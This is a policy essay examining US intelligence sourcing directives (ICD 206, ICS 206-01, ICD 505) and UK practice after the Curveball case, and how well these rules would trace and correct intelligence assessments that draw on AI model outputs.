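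A second directive, ICD 206, sets out how to describe sources. The first version, from October 2007, required "consistent and structured sourcing information" in finished papers, according to FAS's *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities*. A 2015 version, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, replaced it and remains the latest in FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, a public list of these documents. For the types of paper it covers, analysts have to:

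- add a numbered note wherever a judgment depends on a source, and cite the most original usable version of the information;
- identify the originator, such as the agency that published a report or the country whose liaison service supplied it;
- describe anything that affects a source's credibility, such as his access, motives and validation, or possible deception.

The directive also "strongly encouraged" analysts to add a summary that identifies the most important sources and explains which ones really corroborate or contradict each other.

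These rules would have improved the October 2002 estimate. A description of Curveball's access and validation should have revealed that no American had questioned him. Citing the most original source might also have shown that the Vanity Fair article was another version of the major's story. But analysts can describe only what they know, and they would have described the fourth source on mobile plants wrongly because they believed he had direct knowledge. A summary of which sources corroborate each other would have been the most useful protection against double counting, but the rules let analysts leave it out.

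Two exceptions matter here. Analysts remove the sourcing information from papers meant for the public, so readers of a future public dossier still could not check a claim of corroboration. In an urgent case, an agency may also send out a paper without full sourcing if it reissues the paper with the missing information within 30 days, but a government could go to war before then.

ODNI's ICD 206 does not require anyone to find or correct the papers that relied on a source after it proves false. It does require analysts to record their sources, which makes those papers easier to find. Not recalling the major's report was one of the clearest failures before the war, so this is a serious omission unless another rule covers it.

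In Britain, the Committee of Privy Counsellors stressed in July 2004 that SIS needed to scrutinize and validate its human sources effectively. That October, Symons (2004), a Foreign Office minister, told the House of Lords that SIS had investigated further and formally withdrawn both Curveball's reports and those from the 45-minute source chain. She called this "normal practice in such cases". But SIS had also withdrawn reports in July 2003 without telling the prime minister's office. A reform would therefore have to settle who must be told of a withdrawal and who must check the papers that relied on the withdrawn reports, as well as how SIS tests its sources. Symons announced no new rule on these points.

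### Applying those rules to an answer from a model

In December 2024 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued ICS 206-01, a standard for citing public and commercial information. According to Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT*, it was the first version to include requirements for citing AI, and it treats AI tools as sources whose reliability readers must be able to judge. In *ICS 206–01*, a personal blog, Zubic gives analysts a checklist for recording a tool's name, performance, training data, model version and relevant settings.

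The standard's own example may be less demanding. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* quotes the standard's sample description of a generative AI source, which names an invented platform and gives the full prompt, a request for a report on Beijing. The sample as quoted doesn't give a model version. If analysts copied it, readers could judge the prompt but couldn't tell from the description whether two agencies had used the same version.

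It is also unclear whether the standard covers a model that works only on secret reports. Bob Wilkinson, a retired Army intelligence officer, told Federal News Network that the standard applies to analysis that draws on all kinds of sources. But its subject is public and commercial information, so an agency could argue that it doesn't cover a model used to analyze secret evidence on the agency's own classified network.

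In January 2025 ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added broader rules on how the agencies manage AI. Together with the older directives, it covers much of what a careful reader would want to know about a judgment made with a model:

| What a reader would need | Current American rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its version | ICS 206-01 covers citations of AI tools; ICD 505 requires a central registry of the agencies' models | Whether a paper based on secret reports must name the version |
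| The evidence the model received | ICD 505 requires agencies to keep inputs and outputs traceable | Only "to the maximum extent practicable" |
| The prompt and the answer | ICD 206 requires agencies to keep short-lived sources, such as chat transcripts, for at least a year | Whether a year is long enough |
| Whether AI shaped the material | ICD 505 requires agencies to tell recipients of data that AI produced or substantially influenced | Exceptions for security and for protecting sources and methods |
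| Which papers rely on a faulty answer | ICD 505 requires agencies to respond to inaccurate outputs | No stated duty to recall or correct finished papers |

If an American analyst asks a model whether three secret reports on a suspected weapons plant support one another, and uses the answer in an assessment, ICD 206 requires her to cite the three reports. Under ICD 203 she should probably identify the model too, because the directive covers methodologies as well as sources. That wording suits AI well, since a model that interprets reports is more like a methodology than a source.

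A useful citation would give the exact version of the model, the prompt and any standing instructions. It would also list every report the model received, so that an ally could see whether it had given its own model the same ones. The analyst should also record how many times she ran the prompt and how much the answers varied, because Jensen and colleagues found that models often changed their advice on nuclear escalation when given the same prompt again. None of the three directives specifically requires a record of this variation or the number of runs.

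The one-year minimum for keeping transcripts could be too short. The CIA and Defense HUMINT recalled Curveball's reports nineteen months after the October 2002 estimate. With the same delay, an agency that kept the transcript of a model's answer for only the required year could have deleted it before anyone had reason to check it. For estimates with a stated period of validity, agencies have to keep the record for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter, but a short paper written during a crisis might have no such period.

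To trace the consequences of a faulty answer, officials would first have to find every paper that had used the model directly. They could do this with a search if each paper named its model and version. They would then have to find the later papers that cited those papers and check whether the fault had affected each later paper's conclusions. ODNI requires agencies to give at least 30 days' notice of expected model changes that could seriously disrupt another agency's work. Such a notice could prompt a search, but the agencies don't have to carry one out.

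Federal law comes closer to requiring one. According to Congress.wiki's *50 USC 3334m*, ODNI must set minimum guidelines for tracking "adjacent systems, capabilities, or processes" that depend on a model when someone retrains or retires it. The more natural reading is that this covers other software and working procedures, not assessments that ministers have already read, although a generous reading of "processes" might include the writing of assessments.

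ICD 505 mostly does not apply to AI that is free to the public and that agencies use unmodified, on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who asks a free chatbot for background could therefore fall outside most of the directive's rules, though the rules on citing sources might still apply.

Specialists do not consider the matter settled. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, from May 2026, calls for sourcing standards to cover the data an AI model received, its prompts and the reasons for choosing it, and treats ICD 505 as only a partial answer. A month later, The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* still listed the question of what standards should govern AI-generated content in finished intelligence. Pfaff wants analysts to separate AI's contribution from their own, describe their prompts and consult several models. The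 first two measures would help an ally recognize shared advice. Consulting several models would help less than it appears to, because models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes.

CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), based on seven months of research in British intelligence and government, examined whether decision-makers are equipped to judge the uncertainty in assessments that draw on AI. It counts an insight as "AI-enriched" even if only part of it comes from a model, whereas the American test requires notice only if AI produced the material or substantially influenced it. The wider British test would be better for a ministry worried about shared errors, because a model that only summarized the evidence could have left out the same warning for two governments.

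The American rules are weakest between governments. Under ICD 505, the chief AI officer of the intelligence agencies must make their AI work as well as possible with the systems of partners, including foreign governments, and may share AI with those partners where policy allows. More allies could therefore end up using the same model. The central registry is for the American agencies, and they need only notify recipients that AI was involved. A British official who received an American paper with such a notice would still have to ask Washington whether the model was the one his own office had used.
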